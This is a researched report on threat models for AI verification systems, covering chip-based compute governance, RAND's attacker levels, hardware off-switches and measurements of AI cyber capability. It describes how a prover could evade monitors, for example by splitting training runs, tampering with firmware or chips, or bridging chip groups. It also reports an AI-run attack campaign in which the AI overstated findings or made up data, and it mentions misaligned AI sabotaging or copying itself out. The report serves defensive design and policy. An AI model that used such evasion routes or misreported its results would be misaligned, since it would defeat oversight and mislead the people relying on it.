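# Threat Modelling for AI Verification Systems

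## What AI verification must establish, and what a threat model contains

AI verification lets one party check another party's claims about how it develops or uses artificial intelligence. These may be a regulator and a company, or two governments that distrust each other. A working system would let the checking party learn, for example, whether a data centre had trained a larger model than an agreement allows, without revealing the model, the training data or anything else in the building. Nobody has yet built such a system for use between rival states. Many designs exist on paper, and each depends on its threat model, which is a written account of what the system protects, who the adversaries are, what they can do, which routes they could use and which assumptions the design relies on.

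### Why governments might want it, and where they stood in late 2026

Two states may both press ahead with a dangerous kind of AI even though each would prefer that both hold back, because a state that held back alone would fall behind. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma and argue that reliable verification lets states accept deals they would otherwise have to refuse. They cite as precedent the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which new verification methods helped make possible. States can use satellites to see data centres and power lines without anyone's help, but they need the other side's cooperation to learn what the chips inside are computing.

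In July 2026, researchers at the large AI companies wrote in an open letter that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also list verification technology among the seven areas where the US government should act, although they are unsure whether the benefits of pacing AI progress outweigh the drawbacks.

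Governments have moved more slowly, and as reported, none of the recent understandings between the US and China gives either government a way to check the other. In September Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release. When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global AI rules and Xi urged coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement after the meeting that they had agreed to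 keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. The same article reports that the US Commerce Department had that week tightened Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented in overseas data centres. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The United States has a little more domestically, though it is voluntary. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have pledged to hire external auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). A rival state is unlikely to believe auditors hired by the companies they audit.

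### Why chips, and three claims to check

Verification cannot yet rely on inspecting the AI model itself. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, explains that methods for understanding the inside of a model are too weak for even its developers to verify many of its properties. Most proposals therefore rely on compute governance, meaning rules on AI that governments apply through the chips and data centres used to train and run it.

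*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review by a computer engineer at the University of Chester, gives the usual reasons for governing AI through compute. Large training runs are detectable because they need buildings and a lot of electricity. A government can keep chips from a buyer, but it can hardly do the same with an algorithm small enough to email. Computation can also be counted. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a scheme would need the consent of few parties.

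These advantages are shrinking. Developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability, and start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Developers could also hide the size of a training run by splitting it into smaller jobs. Ansari cites a calculation by RAND, a US research institute, that the training of the language model BLOOM, about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could in theory pass as 58 separate jobs of 10²² each. This breaks the assumption that whoever counts the operations can see the whole run. The defence is for computing providers to pool their records. Harack and colleagues pessimistically assume that distributed training will work with little loss, and conclude that small data centres need checking too.

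"Safe AI development" is too vague for any instrument to check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Safe AI Forum, treats turning governance goals into concrete, checkable claims as a separate task. Three such claims come up repeatedly.

*Where a chip is.* The United States restricts which AI chips may go to China, and smugglers get around these restrictions on a large scale. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal for enforcing the restrictions. The claim to check is that a chip is still in the country for which the exporter got a licence.

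Verification must establish how much computation a training run used. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a far stricter agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict the scale of training worldwide. Verification is a key part of their proposal because the parties do not trust each other. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all currently rely on figures that developers report themselves. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters that track these operations, but Nvidia meant them for debugging. Anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access the counters, so they are useful as evidence only if the owner has not tampered with the firmware.

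A verification system may need to establish which model is running. For example, a regulator that approved a model after safety tests may want to know that the data centre serves that model and not an altered version. The model is probably the company's most valuable secret, so the checker must confirm this without receiving the model file. One option is confidential computing, a hardware feature that keeps code and data private while a processor works on them. Both sides review a program, each enters its private data, and each learns only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks this can already support some checks but is unlikely to preserve confidentiality against the full capabilities of a state.

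### When the owner is the attacker

Harack and colleagues use "prover" for the party that tries to show its compliance and "verifier" for the party that judges the evidence. In the cases that matter most here, the prover owns the monitored hardware. Under an agreement between two states, each may be the prover for its own data centres and the verifier for the other's.

This reverses the usual situation in computer security. A bank owns its servers, picks the staff and the locks, and wants the alarm to ring when someone breaks in. A prover also owns the servers and picks the staff, but if it means to cheat, it wants the alarm to stay silent. It also has the device in its own building for years, with nobody watching. Ansari calls this a qualitatively different kind of threat from those that software-based governance faces, because the adversary physically holds the device that is supposed to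 report on it.

The verifier also has interests of its own, and could use a monitoring device inside a data centre that serves an army or an intelligence service to spy. Even a truthful report of where the chips are, or how many there are, can reveal strategic information. Harack and colleagues call this problem the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state fears that what it must reveal to prove its compliance will make it less safe. A prover will therefore want to examine any monitoring device for hidden functions before letting it in. But the more freely the prover can open and study the device, the harder it is for the verifier to be sure that it still works as intended. Much of the engineering in this field aims to produce a single device that satisfies both parties.

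### The parts of a threat model

A simpler example shows what a threat model contains. Suppose a country has promised to leave a hundred crates in a warehouse it owns. Foreign inspectors have fixed a sealed camera to the wall and collect its recordings four times a year.

| Part | What goes into it | The camera in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | What each side stands to lose | The inspectorate needs a true record of the crates, and the owner needs the rest of the warehouse to stay private. |
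| Adversaries and their aims | Who might attack, and to what end | The owner may want to remove crates unnoticed, and the inspectorate may want a look at whatever else is on the floor. |
| Capabilities | The tools, skill, money, time and access of each adversary | The owner's technicians can stand beside the camera every night, while the inspectors get four short visits. |
| Attack surface | All the points at which an attacker can reach or influence the system | The list includes the lens, the casing, the power cable, the clock and the van that delivered the camera. |
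| Trust boundaries | Lines across which a party no longer controls, or no longer trusts, what happens | The inspectorate trusts what goes on inside the casing and nothing that goes on outside it. |
| Assumptions | What the designers take to be true without checking it each time | No crate can leave except through the door that the camera has in view. |
| Acceptable residual risk | The danger that remains after all defences, and that the parties agree to live with | The inspectorate can live with one crate missing for a week, but not with twenty gone for good. |

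The assumptions are usually the most worrying part of a threat model. If the model assumes the warehouse has one door but there is a second, the crates can disappear even though the seal is intact and every recording is genuine. Improving the camera doesn't help; the defence is to survey the building first. Attackers' capabilities matter nearly as much, and security specialists grade attackers by their resources, from amateurs to the best state services.

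A weak check can be worth having even though it leaves residual risk. If a check has a 10% chance of catching a violation in any one month, the chance of catching it at least once in a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. That may be enough against a covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects to stay undetected. The calculation assumes that the months are independent, but against a clever prover they may well not be, because a trick that evades the check in one month will probably work in later months too.

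### Tools that recur

A *hash* is a short string calculated from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same string, and with a good hash function nobody can in practice find a different file that gives that string too. A prover can therefore give the verifier the hash of a model today and keep the model. If the verifier gets to examine the file later, perhaps on a machine that both sides trust, it can use the hash to check whether the file is the same one. This use of a hash is called a cryptographic commitment. It does not establish that the file was the one on the chips.

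A *signature* is a string that the holder of a secret key attaches to a message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. It shows that the message was signed with the secret key and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the message is true. If the warehouse camera signs its pictures, a picture of a painted backdrop will have a valid signature, just as a picture of real crates would.

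In *attestation*, a device produces a signed statement about its identity or the software it runs. On the H100, as Ansari describes it, the keys are fused into the chip at manufacture, the chip verifies the signature on its firmware when it starts, and a separate processor checks the resulting report. An owner who extracted the secret key could sign any statement, so the design has to protect the key from the chip's own owner.

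A *side channel* is an unintended signal, such as timing, power draw or radio emission, that carries information out of a device. Both parties can exploit it. Training BLOOM drew about 150 kilowatts on average, and a load of that size, measured at the scale of a building, helps a verifier notice a large cluster. Much finer measurements of a processor's power use can expose the data it is supposed to protect. Finished products can also carry such signals. In November 2026 the researcher Will Depue claimed that the published weights (the numerical parameters) of six Chinese models carry traces of Nvidia chips whose export to China the US restricts. According to Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets*, his method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose makers had already disclosed their hardware, but so far the claim rests on his analysis alone.

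*Tamper evidence* means that interference leaves a trace, as with a numbered seal on a door. Tamper-proofing is much more demanding, because it requires that interference fail. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right goal against states, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, because a state laboratory can defeat a single chip, but defeating thousands is implausibly expensive, and inspectors can find the marks afterwards. This seems right for attacks that must be repeated on each chip. Tamper evidence is less reassuring where a secret extracted from one chip works on all the others, or where someone has planted a flaw at the factory, which Ansari considers the more serious danger from states.

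### Two literatures that seldom meet

Ansari argues that policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists write nearly all proposals for AI governance, and that they invoke "on-chip metering" or "hardware kill switches" without assessing whether anyone can build them, at what cost, how soon, "and against what threat model". Hardware security engineers rarely address governance.

The review gives examples of missing threat models. In cooperative settings, software that monitors power use, network traffic and similar signals has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work, so a treaty negotiator can learn very little from that figure. The H100's security features were designed to protect customers of a shared cloud from one another, and RAND's researchers, whom Ansari quotes, found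 that the features do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack. The missing threat models may also help explain why experts disagree so widely about cost. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates for hardware-based verification between states that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Some of that range surely reflects real technical disagreement, but experts who assume different attackers will also be estimating the cost of different systems.

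"Nearly all" is probably too harsh, because Ansari's own sources include a circuit-level design for an off-switch inside AI chips and a list of ways someone might attack it. Ansari adds a check of whether the design's transistor budget is large enough to defend against the attacker. The design allows about 40,000 transistors for each of its many small security blocks, which looks tight once the blocks also need protection against side channels and deliberately induced faults. They need that protection because the chip's owner can put it on a laboratory bench.

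## Model-weight security: attacker levels and an attack list made with practitioners

A thief who copies an AI model's weights can run the model without its maker's restrictions. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) asked what it would take to protect weights from attackers ranging from hobbyists to the most capable state agencies. Its threat model is probably the one AI security practitioners know best, partly because so many of them helped to make it. RAND wrote it for companies that want to keep outsiders from their models. Verification needs much of the same material, but it also has to deal with an attacker who owns the facility being verified.

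### How RAND compiled the attack list

RAND interviewed 32 experts according to the report's methods chapter, or 31 according to its conclusion. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security for government national security bodies, and six were prominent in the security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. The researchers also read academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press coverage.

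They included an attack if they found evidence that someone had carried it out in the real world. Without such evidence, they included it if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified that it had happened in cases that never became public. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had stayed secret, so a list drawn only from public cases would leave out much of what states do. As a result, readers have to take a few entries on trust. The final list has 38 attacks in nine categories.

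The experts scored the feasibility of each attack from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each of five levels of attacker. A score is an estimate of how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic protection, and it accounts for whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. RAND showed the experts draft scores, asked for objections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND calls the published scores a "center of mass" of opinion. RAND disregarded an expert's view only when evidence contradicted it, for example when someone called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out several times.

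The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, but disagreed much more about supply chains, physical access, human spies, side channels and what the strongest attackers can do. This is a problem for verification, where those attackers and routes matter most.

### The five attacker levels and the matching security levels

RAND grades operations rather than countries, because the same state may assign a thousand people to one target and five to another. It calls the grades operational capacity levels (OC1 to OC5).

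| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with much less skill and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure or, for the insider, access to sensitive resources |
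| OC4 | 100 people with experience in hacking, spying, physical operations and so on | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The billion-dollar figure understates what an OC5 attacker can do. RAND warns against judging a state by the price of an attack, because a state that has already paid for its tools and access can reuse them for much less. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 operations a year at OC4, but only a handful at OC5. Planning for OC5 therefore also means assuming that the target is among the attacker's top priorities, which seems safe for a treaty limiting a rival's most powerful AI.

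Each attacker level has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. RAND generally assigned a defence to the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 on the attack it counters. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook all eight. SL1 requires only common good practice, such as multifactor authentication. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats and two independent layers of security. SL5 requires eight independent layers and, except for models in production use, a network with no connection to the outside world.

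RAND defines the first four security levels as "likely" to stop their attackers, but says only that SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Some of its experts thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### What changes when the owner is the attacker

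The next table applies RAND's nine categories to a data centre in which a rival state has installed a monitoring device.

| RAND's category (number of attacks) | An example from RAND's list | In a monitored data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Flaws that the vendor does not know about | The owner can search for flaws in the monitor for years. |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Tricking staff | The owner issues most credentials itself and lacks only the verifier's. |
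| Undermining access control (4) | A backdoor in a product | Either state might plant one before the monitor arrives. |
| Bypassing the security system (3) | A less secure copy of the data | The owner might use chips that it never declared. |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Reconstructing a model from its answers | The verifier might learn about the model from the monitor's reports. |
| Access to data or networks (3) | Side channels and wiretaps | The verifier might use the monitor to listen in. |
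| Physical access (7) | Defeating hardware protection | The owner is already in the room. |
| Supply chain (3) | Equipment that the organisation uses | The monitor is such equipment, and both sides have reason to fear it. |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes, extortion and planted staff | Inspectors work on the owner's territory. |

The categories and the advice to treat suppliers and insiders as routes of attack carry over well to verification. The scores don't, because RAND's experts estimated how hard it is for an outsider to reach a machine in someone else's building, and the prover already has physical access to the machine.

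Some of the defences also fail, because they work only if the people protecting the equipment want it protected. SL5 calls for more guards, supervised access for everyone and rigorous inspections of devices, all of which the owner organises. The verifier therefore needs defences that don't depend on the owner's staff, such as seals that its own inspectors check.

RAND considered only the theft of weights, not the integrity of systems. A verifier cares mainly about integrity, because it wants a true record of what the chips did. This difference partly helps the verifier, because a thief needs to succeed only once, while a prover that trains a forbidden model must fool the monitor for the whole training run and then keep the inspectors from finding out.

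For most of its analysis, RAND assumes a foreign state that works in secret, but it warns that companies will find weights much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services run operations on their own soil. Verifiers face a similar problem, because a monitor in a rival's data centre is always on the rival's own soil.

RAND's scheme applies almost unchanged to the prover's own fear that the verifier will spy. The verifier is an outsider whom the prover has agreed to let in, and the prover can treat the monitor like any other equipment from a supplier it distrusts.

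### Protecting ideas as well as weights

Weights are easier to guard than the techniques behind a model because weights are large files and the techniques can be much smaller. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these techniques and keeps the same five attacker levels. The researchers invited 20 experts to a workshop in May 2025, ten in person and ten who contributed separately. The experts judged whether each attack was feasible and whether it could be countered, and the researchers compared the two sets of answers to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. The new list has 44 attacks, including six specific to ideas, such as looking over someone's shoulder or drawing a researcher into conversation. The workshop's experts ranked human intelligence (gathering information through people) as the most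 serious threat.

RAND recommends hardware limits on how fast data can leave the place where weights are stored, although its experts argued heatedly over whether such limits work. A low limit on how fast a verification system can send data out of a data centre can reassure the prover about its weights, but it does very little to protect the prover's ideas. If a monitor can send only 1,000 bits a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leave through it, but a page of text describing a new training method would take less than half a minute. To protect its ideas, the prover has to control what the messages contain, or keep the monitor and the inspectors away from anything that would reveal those ideas.

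At the workshop, some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and rooms shielded against radio emissions were worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. Each group would probably assume a different attacker if it designed a verification system alone, so the choice of whom to invite strongly affects the threat model.

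### Attempts to reach SL5

The SL5 Task Force brings together AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice falls short of SL5 and probably still will when AI systems can automate AI research. Contributors to the first draft of the task force's standard included OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head of information security and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency.

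The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) keeps RAND's OC5 attacker, with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion, but adds research, software and the integrity of the systems to what the defender protects. It also classes a misaligned AI model, which might sabotage research or copy itself out, as a form of insider threat, though it has no defences specific to this threat yet.

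The paper's design puts the weights in enclaves with a physical limit on outgoing data, so a thief who gets past every other defence still can't move the file out. Connections between sites pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the link by itself. Both ideas could be useful in verification, where neither state will want to rely on a single supplier. The paper leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state.

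RAND has become more optimistic, at least about facilities that only run finished models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, 2026) says an SL5 facility of this kind can be built today with proven technologies. It would need fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, which few companies would accept for their ordinary business. Comer and Young's slides on a related design, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), list what they learned from each kind of participant. They learned from the security practitioner that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". A verification device also has a narrow job, so its designers may be able to accept the same restrictions more easily.

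### Whether levels priced in human staff still hold

RAND defined its attacker levels by people, time and money, and AI systems can now do some of the work those people would do. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that cyber operations have rarely had broad strategic effects partly because it is hard to assemble enough experts. If AI removes that difficulty, RAND's attacker levels may be out of date.

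The best measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. For *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), its researchers gave models tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems. They timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and estimated the expert times for the rest. From each model's success rate, they calculated how long a task, measured in expert time, the model could complete with 80% reliability, using at most 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per task. This length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

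In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, so the test can no longer measure the limit of its ability.

AISI also tested models on two simulated networks that require a long chain of steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview took over a 32-step corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed the second network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The networks were small and had no active defenders, and the models started with access, so AISI doesn't claim they would succeed against a defended target.

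An operation at RAND's OC3 level, with ten people working 40 hours a week for three months, takes about 5,200 hours of work. That is more than 400 times as long as the longest task in AISI's suite, which takes an expert 12 hours. If the length of task AI can complete started at 12 hours and doubled every 4.7 months, it would reach 5,200 hours in about three and a half years. This is only an illustration, because AISI warns that its trend is not a forecast, and an operation by ten people is not one very long task. Copies of a model can also work in parallel, which might shorten the time considerably.

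AI has already helped less skilled attackers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes a 2026 account of a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations in one month in early 2025. Until recently, controlled studies showed less benefit. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), commissioned by AISI, tested how much AI helps less skilled people and found no statistically significant gain. By June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) had found that agents available in April made cyberattacks much more accessible than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise.

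IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, which examines an attack campaign run largely through Anthropic's Claude, notes that the attackers exploited existing gaps such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Claude also sometimes overstated its findings or made up data.

RAND's levels hold up fairly well despite this because RAND defined them by comparison. An operation belongs to OC3 if it is roughly comparable to what ten experienced professionals could do in several months, whoever or whatever does the work. An amateur whose AI agents match that is running an OC3 operation, so an attacker's level can't be inferred from its staff or funds. Writers on autonomous attackers already use such comparisons. For example, an article in Just Security defines a highly autonomous cyber agent as one that can do work that currently takes tens of experienced hackers several months and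 at least a million dollars, which is a little above OC3. What human teams can do with that time and money may change, so a threat model that uses RAND's levels should give a date for them.

In verification between states, the attacker is already at OC5. RAND includes decades of access, legal cover and agents inside a supplier at that level, and AI does not supply these. But AI could make skilled hacking less scarce. A state that could previously run only a handful of top-priority operations might then attack many monitors at once, and a design that relies on the attacker's limited attention would lose that protection.

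AISI's caveat about undefended networks is also less reassuring here than it is for a company, because a prover studying a monitor in its own building faces no defenders who might notice and respond. The prover can also try as often as it likes, so its situation is fairly close to AISI's test conditions. AISI did not test attacks on physical hardware, so its results are relevant to the monitor's software but don't show how well the casing and chips would resist attack. The defence is to keep that software small enough for both sides to check completely, and to have inspectors compare it with the agreed version.

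## AI chips with built-in controls: two expert workshops and an attack table

An owner who wants to cheat can unplug a separate monitoring device or route work around it. Several research groups have therefore proposed building the controls into the AI chip or into a sealed case around it. These controls, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, report how the owner uses the chip or limit what the owner can do with it. But the owner is still the attacker and can study the chip for its whole working life.

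To write threat models for these chips, researchers have either gathered specialists and asked them how an owner might defeat each kind of mechanism, or listed the attacks on each part of a single design. The results look quite different, although some of the same people worked on both.

### Two workshops in 2024

RAND's working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Gabriel Kulp and six co-authors, covers threats to AI chips with built-in controls, the routes open to an attacker and possible protections. Kulp and his co-authors were looking for features that might justify exempting some AI chips from US export controls, so they had to plan for chips in foreign data centres. In April 2024 RAND also held a workshop on these mechanisms, with 13 participants from industry, civil society and government.

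At another workshop, in August 2024, researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy discussed how each mechanism might work, how an owner might attack it and what research was still missing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Six of its ten authors are hardware-security academics at universities in the United States, Singapore and the Netherlands.

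O'Gara and colleagues' most serious doubt is about components that chips already have, such as protected memory, operation counters and trusted execution environments. Their makers designed them to resist other attackers and did not plan for an owner who can open the machine without supervision. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if an international agreement depended on these components, they would become much more attractive targets and a successful attack would do more harm. They therefore want researchers to test the components again, this time against such an owner.

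Protective cases have a similar problem, because much of the research on tampering concerns smart cards and small controllers, which use very little power. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its case has to let heat out without giving an attacker a way in. Manufacturers also assemble AI chips from several pieces of silicon, and an attacker may be able to separate and recombine these without altering any of them. The paper cites reports from November 2023 of something similar on an industrial scale, with assembly lines converting consumer graphics cards for AI data centres. The defence is to pair components, so that each one checks the identity of the others and will not work in a new combination.

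Attackers' tools are improving. Electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and ion beams, which can alter them, are getting cheaper, and attackers now use machine learning to interpret side channels. As chips grow more complex, their security circuits become harder for an attacker to find, but so do malicious circuits that an inspector is looking for and that someone planted at the factory.

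The paper also questions the assumption that a cheat would have to break into every chip to defeat the "fixed set", an idea from the RAND working paper. In a fixed set, the manufacturer would join a group of chips that can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside, so that nobody could combine many groups into one large training cluster. But a few compromised devices could be enough to carry averaged training updates between the groups. Better decentralised training methods would help the cheat further, because they need less data to pass between groups. The defence therefore has to cover the links between groups as well as the chips inside them.

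O'Gara and colleagues also take the owner's fears seriously. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which had a deliberate backdoor for government agencies. It was not widely used because of worries about privacy and technical weaknesses. The paper suggests publishing the design of any new mechanism so that owners can see what it does. Chip makers may object that this would also help people who want to copy or break their products.

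Unlike RAND's list of attacks on model weights, the lists in this paper have no feasibility scores. A government could use these lists to decide what to test, but not to judge whether a mechanism would withstand attacks by a particular rival.

Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, reviewed the RAND working paper and a similar report by the Washington think tank CNAS (2024). He thinks a state that can obtain many chips can usually overcome physical defences, so he looks at how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. If every chip has the same software flaw, an attacker who finds it can defeat them all cheaply. If each chip has its own key, and extracting a key takes custom equipment, the attacker must repeat the work for every chip. Rohlf argues that the cost must rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. He also notes that the iPhone's security chip, which CNAS discusses,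 has held up well, but that a state would invest far more in defeating an export control than anyone invests in unlocking a phone.

### Offline licensing

The RAND and CNAS papers both propose licences for chips. Under offline licensing, a chip works normally only while it has a valid licence from a regulator or another authoriser, and the chip checks the licence itself. Paid software uses similar licences, and Intel already sells access to some processor features this way.

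Kulp and his co-authors divide the mechanism into a licence that sets how much work the chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The meter could count operating time, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory. James Petrie, who later designed the embedded off-switch, prefers clock cycles because they are fairly easy to count, harder to falsify and a good proxy for the number of operations in training.

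An owner might try to forge a licence, use one twice or copy it to another chip. Each of these attacks breaks a different assumption, and O'Gara and colleagues give Petrie's defences:

* The authoriser signs every licence, and the chip stores the matching public key in memory that the owner can't change.
* Each licence has a number, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last one it accepted.
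* Each licence names the one chip it is for.

These defences protect only the licence. An owner could still interfere with the meter or get around the throttle. The chip also has to keep its count when it loses power, or the owner could erase the record by switching it off. An owner might also save up licences and use them all at once. A clock inside the chip would counter this by letting old licences expire.

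Petrie's first design would have put all this into firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) argues that existing chips could support a minimal version within a year if they had certain fairly common security features. That speed is an advantage because manufacturers take years to bring out a new chip. But a skilled attacker with physical access could target the few components the firmware relies on. Petrie acknowledged this weakness a year later, when he proposed a replacement.

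### An off-switch in thousands of places

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the licence check across the whole chip. Each chip would contain thousands of small, independent circuits called security blocks, and each block would control a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as addition or data routing. Petrie calls the parts of the chip that the blocks control the "essential logic".

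A block starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on. It generates a random number, called a nonce, which the owner passes to the authoriser. The authoriser returns a licence signed for that nonce. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance, then subtracts one for every operation it permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the essential logic. The chip therefore needs regular permission to keep working. An ordinary "off" signal would be unreliable because a thief could block it by keeping a stolen chip offline in a shielded room.

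The nonce stops the owner from reusing a licence, as long as nonces almost never repeat. Petrie uses 128-bit nonces, which have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, licensed twice a day for five years, would use about 3.7 × 10¹² licences. Petrie's total is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error, but even with his total, the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is only about 10⁻²⁵.

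His threat model has two attackers. The primary one is a secret project outside government, with about $1 billion and strong hardware expertise, that wants to unlock chips at scale without anyone noticing. The harder one to stop is a state that has the chips and attacks them openly. It may have helped to design or manufacture them, and it may know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography. The primary attacker has the same budget as RAND's OC5 but lacks the access and tools that a leading state has built up over decades, so a design that stops it might well fail against an OC5 operation.

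Petrie also limits the security goal to preventing unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips, so an attacker who unlocks a few in a laboratory has not defeated the system. To protect the owner from the authoriser, he requires that nobody can use the blocks to shut down legitimate work, change its results or secretly send out data.

The table gives the main attacks he considers, with the assumption that each one breaks.

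| Attack | Assumption it breaks | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Licence reuse | A licence works only once. | The block accepts only a licence made for its current nonce. |
| Execution bypass | All useful work passes through a security block. | Auditors check in the chip's layout that several blocks guard every path. |
| Induced faults, by disturbing the voltage or using a laser | The block carries out its check correctly. | The attacker must disturb thousands of separate circuits, which run their checks at random times and can detect interference. |
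| Physical editing of circuits | The owner can't rewire the chip. | The circuits are too fine for most editing tools, and the security transistors sit right beside ones that the chip needs. |
| Extraction of secrets | Secrets on the chip stay there. | The main design stores only a public key, so there is no secret to extract. |
| Supply-chain compromise | The finished chip matches the approved design. | Auditors take apart and image a sample of finished chips. |
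| Weak cryptography | Only the key holder can produce a valid licence. | Different blocks use different algorithms, and some use no cryptography. |
| Theft of the authoriser's key | The authoriser alone controls the key. | Several parties must sign together, and each batch of chips has its own key. |

Anyone who disagrees with Petrie can point to a row in his table and say which defence is too weak. The August workshop's paper is harder to check this way because it covers whole families of mechanisms. But a single designer can easily overlook a kind of attack that a group of specialists would have raised. Petrie also co-wrote the workshop paper, and many of its concerns about tampering appear in his table.

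#### What the blocks cost, and what redundancy buys

Most of a block's circuitry is for checking signatures. Petrie cites a compact design from smart-card research that needs about 9,000 logic gates, which at four transistors per gate is 36,000 transistors. With the remaining logic, he allows 40,000 per block. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the share taken by 10,000 blocks is:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5%

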